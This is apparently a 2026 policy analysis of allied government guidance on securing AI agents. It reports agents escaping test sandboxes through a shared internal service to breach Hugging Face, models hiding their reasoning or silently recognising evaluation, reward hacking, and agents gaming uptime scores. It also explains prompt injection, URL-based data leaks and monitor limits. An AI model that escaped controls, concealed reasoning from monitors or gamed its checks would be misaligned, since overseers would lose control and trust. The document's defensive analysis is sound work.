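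Written reasoning may also become less informative without such a mistake. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

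### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes internally, called activations, instead of the text it writes. The agencies recommend using them "to ensure observability" of an agent's decisions. These tools might reveal a shortcut that the written reasoning omits.

One kind is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies such cheating and that the company's probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result.

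Another method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations and another to rebuild the original numbers from that description. The pair scores higher when the rebuilt numbers match the originals more closely. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but hadn't written this. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

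Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view in December 2025. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, found that most existing techniques struggled with long tasks in complex environments, the kind of task many agents do.

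Nobody seems to have used these tools on the July incident. Henry searched the METR and OpenAI reports and found no mention of interpretability or activations. METR couldn't question the main model involved. Henry argues that nobody read the model's internals, and that this doesn't prove they were impossible to read.

"Ensure" is therefore too strong a word for what interpretability can do. Most operators can't use interpretability anyway, because they rent a model over the internet and can't access its activations. An operator that runs an open-weight model itself could try the tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. For everyone else, records of what the agent did are more dependable evidence.

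### Who answers for an agent

The agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but don't explain how. A risk owner is normally the person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and answers for the outcome. For the payment agents, the head of accounts payable would be a better choice than an IT administrator because they know what a wrong payment costs and which checks the business can tolerate.

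The owner needs the authority to stop the agent without asking the team that built it, and a deputy who can do so at night. The owner must also have access to the logs and hear about changes to the agent's model, tools and permissions. If the administrator had told the owner about the change at 08:52, someone could have tested the agent before it made another payment.

The policy should specify who deals with customers and regulators after an error, and who pays for it. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* recommends including lawyers in the project team from the start, which makes it easier to design consent and record-keeping into the system.

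One prerequisite in the guidance's appendix is that organisations use only components that the system's owner "fully understands". This would be very hard to meet, because nobody fully understands an LLM, and the agencies say agents' internal workings are often opaque. It would be more realistic to expect the owner to know what each component can access, what happens if it fails and how to switch it off.

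Responsibility is harder to settle when several companies are involved. Suppose one company developed the model, a vendor sold the retrieval agent, and the operator's administrator removed the agent's access. The vendor could blame the administrator for the overpayment. The operator could reply that the vendor's agent should have reported the failed search, and the vendor might then blame the model.

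The guidance addresses most of its practices to two of these parties at once and doesn't settle which company must keep the complete log, for how long, or whether the others may see it. It also sets no deadline for a vendor to warn its customers about a fault, and it doesn't decide who must pay for the error, which is a question of law and contract.

This gap predates the guidance. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* stressed the need to agree on baseline responsibilities for each party in an agent's life cycle. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper written for a 2026 conference, points out that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an agent, which blurs responsibility.

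Until common rules exist, operators can settle much of this in their contracts. A contract might require the vendor to export full tool logs, keep them for a year and report serious faults within three days. A small company may not be able to get those terms from a large vendor, but it can still record every request and response at its own gateway without the vendor's help.

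## Treating agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity

Most of the controls in the guidance, such as short-lived credentials and audit logs, predate AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a "separate or standalone discipline".

### The argument and its concessions

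The agencies treat AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. An agent runs on software and hardware, communicates over networks and uses other digital services, so it faces many of the same threats as a mail server. They add that the distinction between AI risks and other security risks disappears as organisations build AI into more of their work. In their procurement scenario, an attack starts in a compromised tool, passes through an agent and ends in a fraudulent payment. A company with separate AI and IT security teams would first have to decide which team should investigate the attack.

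Using existing frameworks also saves work, because a company that already has an incident response team, regular access reviews and a process for accepting risks can extend these to cover agents. The agencies consider this especially important because autonomy can amplify ordinary weaknesses. An employee may never notice that their account can delete a shared folder, but an agent with the same access might delete it to free disk space.

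The agencies concede that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents. For example, many companies review access every quarter by asking managers what each employee still needs, but an agent could create and retire thousands of sub-agents between reviews. The threat of dismissal, which may stop an employee from borrowing a colleague's password, does not deter an agent.

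The agencies ask for AI-specific practices alongside established controls because agentic systems are harder to secure than traditional ones, and the standards and tools for them are immature. Their position is therefore more moderate than the phrase "AI systems are IT systems" suggests, but they still want the same people and processes to manage both the new practices and the established controls.

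### What each framework contributes

Secure by Design is the principle that a product's maker, rather than its customers, should do most of the work of securing it. A vendor following it would ship an agent with logging on and minimal permissions. By contrast, Microsoft's Entra by default allows every token request from an agent.

The central policy decision point that the agencies recommend is part of the zero trust architecture that NIST published in 2020. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request regardless of where it comes from, whereas older networks often trusted anything inside the firewall.

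Zero trust suits agents well because a hijacked agent usually works from inside the network with valid credentials. NIST's architecture grants access for a session, while the agencies want a check on each request. The stricter rule makes sense for an agent that might read a malicious email halfway through a session, but zero trust can't make up for a badly written access policy.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary process with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company considering a recruitment agent would name someone responsible for it, work out whom it affects, test it for errors and bias, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework covers much more than security, including fairness and privacy, but it doesn't specify technical details such as firewall settings.

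ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life, including retirement. The Five Eyes guidance's four stages end with operation. This is a significant omission because an abandoned agent may still have a working account. An operator could use the ETSI standard to fill that gap.

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists describe attacks and weaknesses, so they are most useful for threat modelling. In ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE sorts attacks on AI by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve) and technique (how they try to achieve it). Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). For example, a technique that has worked only in research is rated "feasible". A small security team can therefore start with the attacks that criminals already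 use.

OWASP is an open community that publishes ranked lists of security risks. The agencies cite its lists for web applications, LLM applications and agents. The agent list dates from December 2025 and covers risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents, which have no equivalent in a single exchange with a chatbot, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

The agencies write that ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list focus on LLM vulnerabilities and may miss attacks unique to agents. This was already out of date for ATLAS, because MITRE and the security company Zenity had added 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which the agencies include in their reading list.

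### Existing controls and their gaps

| Risk category | Existing controls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Least privilege, expiring credentials, zero trust | A standard way to record who authorised a chain of agents |
| Design and configuration | Safe defaults, network segmentation, checks on each request | An agreed set of baseline controls for agents |
| Behaviour | Sandboxes, enforced limits, human approval | A reliable test of how an agent will behave outside the test |
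| Structural | Approved suppliers, software inventories, rate limits | Routine analysis of how agents and tools interact |
| Accountability | Audit logs, incident response, named owners | Agreed duties for developers, vendors and operators |

Standards bodies could fill most of these gaps by agreeing on formats, settings and duties, but closing the behaviour gap requires research that nobody has finished. An organisation can require agents to be tested before use, but no existing test can assure it that an agent will respect its limits when a task goes wrong.

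### The 18 prerequisites

Four of the ten design items in the guidance's appendix concern access. They call for least privilege, tightly limited permissions and expiring credentials, as well as narrowing an agent's privileges for each sub-task and revoking any extra ones immediately afterwards.

The other six design items cover the system around the agent. The agencies want strong authentication, secure protocols with safe defaults, and integrity and freshness checks on messages. They recommend frameworks such as zero trust, OAuth 2 and OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a list of requirements for testing web applications. The infrastructure should provide a secure sandbox with encryption, rate limits and input cleaning. Designers should also make the system transparent enough for operators to detect signs of deception.

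The guidance's eight development items start with consulting secure development principles from the US Department of War, along with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework or SLSA, a scheme for protecting software from tampering before it reaches the customer. Developers should also manage the risks of third-party code, keep the application's scope small, monitor its components and use only those the owner fully understands. The remaining items are to apply existing governance policies, model threats, and plan and rehearse incident response.

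Only the appendix's item on deception would look out of place in a checklist for ordinary software. This fits the agencies' argument, and it means an organisation with good security has already done much of the work. It also makes the appendix an incomplete test of readiness. For threat modelling, the appendix names OWASP's web application list and MITRE's general ATT&CK framework, but not ATLAS or OWASP's lists for LLMs and agents, so an organisation that used only the appendix could overlook prompt injection.

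A council that buys a finished agent can't carry out most of the development items itself, but it can ask the vendor for evidence that they were done, such as a component inventory and the date of the last incident exercise. The council still has to handle access, monitoring and its own incident plan.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Checking each component separately can miss accidents that happen even when every component works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the agencies recommend, looks for unsafe interactions between components. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The devices and the ferries both worked as designed, but when the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars.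 The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA treats safety and security as control problems. A controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback to estimate the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies this to a spacecraft that crashed on landing. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the software wrongly registered a landing and switched off the engines in mid-air.

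The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst decides which losses to prevent and which system states could cause them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The third and fourth steps identify how each command could be unsafe and what might lead a controller to give an unsafe command.

Suppose an agent installs security patches on a company's payroll server and then restarts it. The loss to prevent is staff going unpaid, and the dangerous state is the server being down during a payment run. The agent controls the server through the restart command and gets feedback from a monitoring tool that reports how busy the server is.

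| How the restart could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't restart the server when it should | The patch never takes effect, and a known flaw stays open |
| The agent restarts it when it shouldn't | The server goes down while sending payments to the bank |
| The timing or order is wrong | The restart begins before the patch has finished installing |
| The process ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent reports success before the payroll program is running again |

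The agent could restart the server during a payment run even if nothing malfunctions. The payroll program sends payments in batches and waits for the bank to confirm each one. It uses almost no computing power while it waits, so the monitoring tool correctly reports a load of 2%. The agent's rule is to restart the server when the load is below 5%, so it does. The restart leaves half the staff unpaid, and if the payroll team simply runs the job again, the other half may be paid twice.

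Least privilege wouldn't prevent a patching agent from restarting the server during a payment run, because the agent needs permission to restart servers. An input filter wouldn't prevent it either, because the input would contain nothing suspicious. The analysis produces a rule forbidding such restarts. To enforce it, the company could have the payroll program set a lock at the start of each run, and make the restart service refuse requests until the program removes the lock. If the lock delays a patch for more than three days, the service should alert a person, since a stuck lock would otherwise leave the flaw unpatched.

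The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, which considers deliberate interference. In this example, an attacker could keep the server unpatched by setting the lock and leaving it on, so only the payroll program's account should be able to set it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that reschedules meetings and emails the attendees. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers derive a rule that every email must leave out details that should be kept private from the recipient, and they want a program outside the agent to enforce it.

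The researchers tested the rules on a formal model of the system. The checking software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The result is promising, but they have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The method also relies on accurate labels. If the calendar wrongly marks the appointment's title as public, the email can still include it.

STPA can take a lot of time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Reviewing the scenarios at ten minutes each would take about 53 hours. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA costs much less than traditional methods and finds more problems, but they helped develop it. Most organisations should probably reserve it for the few agent actions that could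 cause serious harm.

CAST, the method the agencies recommend for investigating incidents, applies the same theory. If the agent interrupted the payroll, an investigator looking for a broken component would find none and might blame the engineer who chose the 5% threshold. An investigator using CAST would ask what information each person and program was acting on, and why their actions seemed reasonable. The engineer may not have known that the payroll program sits nearly idle during a run, and the payroll team may not have known that an agent could restart the server. The company would then need to add the lock and improve how its teams share such information.

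Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have corrected that flaw. An agent can also repeat a harmful action because it lacks feedback, and a stricter instruction won't provide that feedback.

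### Progress on the gaps in 2026

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects the controls relevant to one kind of system and adapts them to it. An overlay for agents could, for example, specify how the usual rules for opening and closing accounts apply to a short-lived sub-agent. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) quotes NIST's view that AI brings distinct risks but that "familiar SP 800-53 controls" provide a foundation for addressing them.

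NIST proposed five control overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the only outline available covered predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) NIST has moved faster on terminology, publishing a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI in November to give later standards a common language (Hamin, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026).

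OWASP released a new list of LLM risks in August. It kept the same ten categories, with prompt injection still first, but excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, moved up to third. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the ranking draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. It adds that OWASP now says nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so designers should assume that attackers will fool the model. The incident data makes the ranking more credible, but such databases mostly contain flaws that someone found and reported, so they would probably miss an agent that overpaid a supplier without anyone noticing.

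In September, the same OWASP project, the GenAI Security Project, adopted the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The standard defines points in an agent's software where a separate policy can inspect and control what the agent does. A company could then write one rule, such as "no payments to new suppliers", and apply it to agents from several vendors, provided those vendors adopt the standard.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, so an organisation can look up a vulnerability and see which of its existing controls apply. This does some of the matching that the Five Eyes guidance leaves to readers.

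MITRE has moved quickest. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 new case studies and a change to monthly updates. In October, MITRE also added AI techniques to ATT&CK, its general framework. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists prompt injection and stealing data through AI agents among them. Security teams that use ATT&CK but have never used ATLAS will now come across these two techniques.

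### Sharing information about attacks

The agencies ask security practitioners to share threat intelligence about agents, work with AI developers and governments, and agree on common names for attacks. Without common names, two victims may not realise that they faced the same attack. If a bank reports a "poisoned tool" and a hospital reports the same attack as a "malicious connector", an analyst searching for either term will find only one case.

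In February, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated threats to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The team matched the behaviour it found to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks, so such a report is more useful to a defender than a list of separate incidents.

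Threat intelligence normally concerns attackers, so it can miss cases where an agent causes harm by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers those cases. The agencies advise organisations to prepare for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, and to score near-misses as well. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to operators.

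### Whether agents need dedicated rules

The best argument for integration is that familiar weaknesses still cause much of the damage. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after escaping through a shared internal service, and found credentials in a public dataset. Better isolation and credential management would have helped whether the intruder was an agent or a person. The October practices also rely heavily on existing rules. Of the ten technical controls under the first practice, eight cite NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and another cites its incident response guide. Only the advice to give agents clear task instructions has no such reference.

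Attacks by criminals' agents also support this approach. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that these tools make intrusions faster and more numerous without changing the techniques or the flaws they exploit. Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) reports that NCSC-UK likewise found nothing new in the weaknesses involved. This is good evidence for keeping up ordinary defences, but it is not much of a guide to how an organisation should control its own agents.

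A separate discipline for agent security could also produce competing rules. Hayes writes that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are each defining rules for agents without formal coordination. A small company has little chance of following three sets of agent rules on top of its existing security policy.

The main argument for dedicated rules is that agents can exceed their authority without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, but an agent might also make an unauthorised purchase with its own valid account. A security team looking for an intruder could find none and close the case. Two of the agencies behind the May guidance evidently thought existing definitions didn't cover this well enough, since they helped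 write a new one five months later.

Ordinary software also does much the same thing each time, so a company can test it once and approve it until someone changes it. Agents are less consistent, so change management needs an extra rule requiring new tests for each new model.

Agent security is better managed as part of ordinary cybersecurity, though some of the technical work needs its own rules. A typical company might add agents to its existing asset register, access reviews and incident plan, and write a few extra rules on who can stop an agent, when to retest it and what counts as a control incident. Companies that train models or let agents work for days without supervision need much more detailed rules, and probably specialist staff. Those specialists should still report to the head of security, who controls the networks and accounts that an agent would use to cause harm.

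## The guidance among allied publications on AI security

The May guidance is one of several documents on AI security that the five countries' cybersecurity agencies have worked on with partners since 2023. Each covers a different part of an AI system. The earlier ones say little about agents. Several publications since May have gone further than the guidance on particular points.

### Four earlier documents

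NCSC-UK and CISA led the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, with agencies from 18 countries taking part. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, the same stages as the May 2026 guidance, and mainly address companies that provide these systems. In April 2024, the NSA led *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run a system someone else developed. It concentrates on the computers and connections around the model, and on protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that an attacker could copy to steal the model.

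*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025. It covers the data that organisations use to train and run AI, including data that an attacker has altered and data that no longer reflects current conditions. Another document, led by Australia, covers the AI supply chain, which includes the datasets, models, software, hardware and services that organisations get from others.

A company with a procurement agent could follow all four and still not know how much authority to give it.

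| Earlier document | What it would help the company do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Development (2023) | Ask whether the vendor tested the system against attacks such as prompt injection | How the finance system can tell which agent is calling it |
| Deployment (2024) | Protect the server, the model and the connections to them | What the agent may do with its own valid account |
| Data security (2025) | Check that supplier records are genuine and unaltered | Whether a payment based on correct records needs approval |
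| Supply chain | Vet the tools and models it buys | How far one compromised tool could use the agent's access |

The agencies had partly addressed the problem in the 2023 guidelines by advising developers to restrict the possible actions of any AI component that can, for example, change files. But this was a single point in a document about AI systems in general, and they gave no advice on how to choose or enforce the restrictions.

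### What was new in May

The earlier documents are mostly about protecting an AI system from attackers, while the May guidance is also about protecting other systems from the AI. This is why so much of it concerns agents' identities, the authority they pass to each other and the actions that need a person's approval, and why it has a risk category for agents that misbehave without an attacker.

The guidance also departed from the earlier documents by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The earlier documents focused on how to secure an AI system rather than which jobs to give it. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that organisations should use agents "primarily" for such tasks, but the agencies used the stricter word "only".

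Wright (2026), in *Strong Governance Is Not Optional*, calls the guidance the first that these agencies have coordinated specifically on agentic AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also described it as a first. The claim seems correct if it is limited to guidance specifically about agents. The same six agencies had already given some advice on agents in December 2025, in their principles for AI in operational technology, which cover every kind of AI in industrial plants. Singapore had published a government document on agents in January 2026, so the guidance was not the first from any government.

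### The June warning and the case for speed

Seven weeks after the guidance, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a much more urgent message, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026). They warned that advanced models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

The statement addresses leaders rather than engineers. According to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, it asks them to assess their risk and readiness, put basic security controls first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and stay involved as the threat changes. New Zealand's cyber chief, Catriona Robinson, said that AI shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. She told organisations to expect breaches and prepare to contain them.

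The agencies also want organisations to use AI to defend themselves. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* lists uses such as finding vulnerabilities, monitoring for unusual behaviour and responding faster to incidents. This seems to conflict with the May guidance's advice to adopt agents slowly.

Most of what the agencies want done quickly doesn't conflict with the May guidance. Patching and better passwords don't require an agent, and many defensive uses of AI need few privileges. A tool that reads a copy of a company's code and lists possible flaws can't break anything, and a false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an engineer's time. But the task isn't "non-sensitive", because a list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker, so the May rule would forbid it if read literally.

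The Australian Signals Directorate pushed harder for speed in a series of updates on advanced models. It published the first two on 9 April and 8 May. The third, which discusses patches from June, also describes harnesses, the software around a model (ASD, 2026). It says a good harness running mid-tier models can match the security results of the best models, so an organisation can defend itself without access to the best models.

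One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. Some look for flaws, while others debate whether the flaws are real or try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Microsoft reports that MDASH helped its researchers find vulnerabilities in Windows. Microsoft's June release fixed 206 vulnerabilities, its most in any monthly update, although the directorate doesn't specify how many of them MDASH found.

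The same harness can help an attacker. The directorate therefore argues that defenders will have an advantage only if they adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers do, and have enough people to check and fix what the tools find. The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose a scan of a company's software reports 400 possible flaws, of which 100 are real. If it takes half an hour to check each report and four hours to fix each real flaw, the work takes:

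*400 × 0.5 + 100 × 4 = 600 hours*

This work would take one engineer 15 weeks. A company that rushes to buy the scanner without anyone to do the work gains little except a dangerous list.

The directorate promised practical guides to using harnesses in cyber defence. ASD has also released guidance on how a harness affects the security, governance and operational risk of an agentic system. Like the May guidance, it concerns the risks of agents rather than their use by defenders.

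NCSC-UK was more cautious about copying attackers' use of AI. In September, its *One does not simply defend agentically* argued that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, because attackers face largely technical problems while defenders face largely political ones. For example, an attacker may not care if its agent crashes the victim's mail server. A defender must first persuade several departments to give its agent access, and if that agent crashes the server, the defender has caused the outage the agent was meant to prevent. This caution fits the May guidance better than a race to adopt tools does.

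### Britain's posts of May and August

NCSC-UK published its summary of the guidance, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), on 15 May. The post is more direct about responsibility than the guidance is. As reprinted by New Business, it asks organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. Incentives matter because a manager with an automation target has a reason to leave a doubtful agent running.

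That summer, AI models broke into real systems during tests, which prompted Britain to go beyond the joint advice. On 4 August, NCSC-UK issued a statement calling for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to UK Defence Journal. On 20 August, it published practical advice that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as interim, pending formal guidance.

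The August advice is mainly for people who build environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* adds that the advice is for organisations of all sizes, while the Australian Signals Directorate lists only government, infrastructure and large organisations as the audience for the May guidance.

NCSC-UK's most useful addition is a four-level scale for network access, set out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). The last column of the table applies the levels to an agent that summarises emails.

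| Level | What the agent can reach | What this means for an email agent (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | A malicious email could get it to send a customer list to any website |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can reach the mail server and the model, but not the attacker's website |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | Another program has to copy the emails into the sandbox |
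| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model inside the sandbox | The company has to host the model itself |

Heaton points out that this matters even for agents with read-only access. An agent can leak data without changing anything, by putting the data in a web address and opening it. Level 2 blocks this if no approved destination can pass data to strangers, but it offers less protection if one can. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal package service they were allowed to use.

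Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a similar scale for separating an agent from other software. It ranges from running the agent alongside other programs with no isolation to giving it its own hardware. NCSC-UK also warns that agents may find weaknesses in their sandboxes, so it wants several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings.

The August advice covers some problems that the May guidance does not. NCSC-UK warns that an agent may lose important instructions when the harness shortens a long conversation, as happened when an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails. It suggests repeating critical instructions and tells operators not to rely on prompts alone.

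The advice on stopping an agent is also more specific. NCSC-UK wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It notes that ending the agent's program may not be enough, so operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. This makes sense because an agent may have started sub-agents on other machines. If they all depend on the same model service, cutting that connection prevents them from choosing another action.

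Another suggestion is to make agents easy for outsiders to identify. An operator can send an agent's traffic from an internet address whose owner anyone can look up, or add identifying information to its messages. A company that notices strange requests would then know whom to contact. After its July breach, Hugging Face did not know for several days that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. Traceable addresses might have helped, but only for direct connections. When one of those agents used an outside screenshot service to fetch data, the requests would have reached Hugging Face from the service's address instead.

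NCSC-UK also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff can watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. This is a simple version of the graduated autonomy in the May guidance, and an organisation can adopt it without buying anything.

### The American practices for tests that go wrong

Two press reports gave different accounts of the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described them as guidance on securing test sandboxes. Four days later, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) described ten practices for handling incidents.

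The two articles describe the same document. Johnson's quotations about "novel considerations", hidden communication and red teaming match its text. Townsend's ten practices, and the order of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, match its table of contents. Readers could mistake it for two documents because Johnson concentrates on the first practice, while Townsend's headline covers the whole list. The file name in Johnson's link, which refers to election mail, could add to the confusion.

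*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) has a much narrower audience than the May guidance, and that audience excludes most companies that use agents. Its practices particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

The technical controls seem to respond to the events of the summer. The three agencies advise discarding test machines after one use, so that one agent can't leave notes for the next. They want agents to communicate only through intended channels, and any network traffic to pass through a monitored gateway. They also advise organisations to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Perhaps the most important change is that they tell organisations to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the set-up.

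The category of "control incidents" also excludes anything an attacker instructed, so it separates faults that the May guidance groups together. An agent that disables required updates to improve its uptime score could cause a control incident. An email agent that follows a planted instruction would not, nor would the update agent that deletes firewall logs for a malicious insider.

This distinction helps investigators choose the right remedy, but they can't always make it in the first hour. Disabled updates look the same whether the agent was gaming its score or had just read a malicious web page. An operator should therefore contain the agent before classifying the incident.

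Organisations should also tell affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly, and check that containment works before they restart an agent. According to Johnson, senior executives should hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or resume work. OpenAI's quick return to cyber testing in July shows why executives should be involved.

Johnson writes that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI, but their advice in the supporting quote is slightly different. They recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems, and using AI for this only where an unplanned action couldn't harm critical systems. The wider concern is still reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much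 data for people to read.

### When the agents belong to the attacker

The CISA alert of 30 November, to which Canada's Cyber Centre contributed, warns that attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to many incidents in federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but it gives no total. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) dates the alert to 30 November, while some coverage gives 1 December, when CISA emailed it to subscribers.

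Britain's NCSC had published a similar warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a week before. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. These attacks use frameworks that security testers originally developed to find weaknesses with permission. Criminals can now run the frameworks cheaply on open models, or on commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

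To defend against attackers' agents, CISA recommends reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, patching quickly, using phishing-resistant login methods and dividing networks into segments. It also suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity, since an automated intruder may try many routes at once. An organisation can't give an attacker's agent a narrow credential or require a person to approve its actions, as it can with its own agents.

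CISA recommends that organisations name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. The Australian Signals Directorate has proposed a similar condition for defensive AI agents, whose autonomous actions should be narrow, preapproved and reversible. An organisation that has already listed approved actions for its staff would have a good starting point for deciding what an agent could do on its own.

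### How the documents compare

| Document | Audience | Main threat | How firm | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May | Developers, vendors and operators | An organisation's own agents, with or without an attacker | A limit to low-risk tasks | 108 practices, but few exact settings |
| Five Eyes statement, June | Senior leaders | Attackers who use AI | Urgent, but general | Four broad requests |
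| NCSC-UK advice, August | Builders of environments for autonomous agents | Unintended actions and escapes | Always use a sandbox, and match autonomy to risk | Scales for network access and isolation |
| US practices, October | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Agents that break limits without an attacker | Voluntary, including reports to government | Ten practices in five stages |
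| CISA alert, November | People who defend networks | Attackers' agents | Act immediately | A short list of familiar measures |

None of these documents creates a legal duty. The November alert comes closest because it refers readers to a CISA patching directive that federal civilian agencies must follow, but that directive was already in force and the alert adds nothing to it.

The agencies' tone is most urgent on attackers who use AI and most patient on organisations adopting it. Someone who read only the June statement might buy AI tools too quickly, while someone who read only the May guidance might not realise how little time there is to fix old weaknesses.

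### What happened to the May recommendations

| Recommendation in May | Later advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Repeated in August, October and November | Unchanged |
| A separate identity and short-lived credentials for each agent | In August, NCSC-UK adds a proxy that supplies credentials without showing them to the agent | Repeated, with an improvement |
| A sandbox for testing and early use | Always in August, and on single-use machines where possible in October | Sharpened |
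| No write access to logs | Logs that nobody can alter, where possible, in August | Sharpened |
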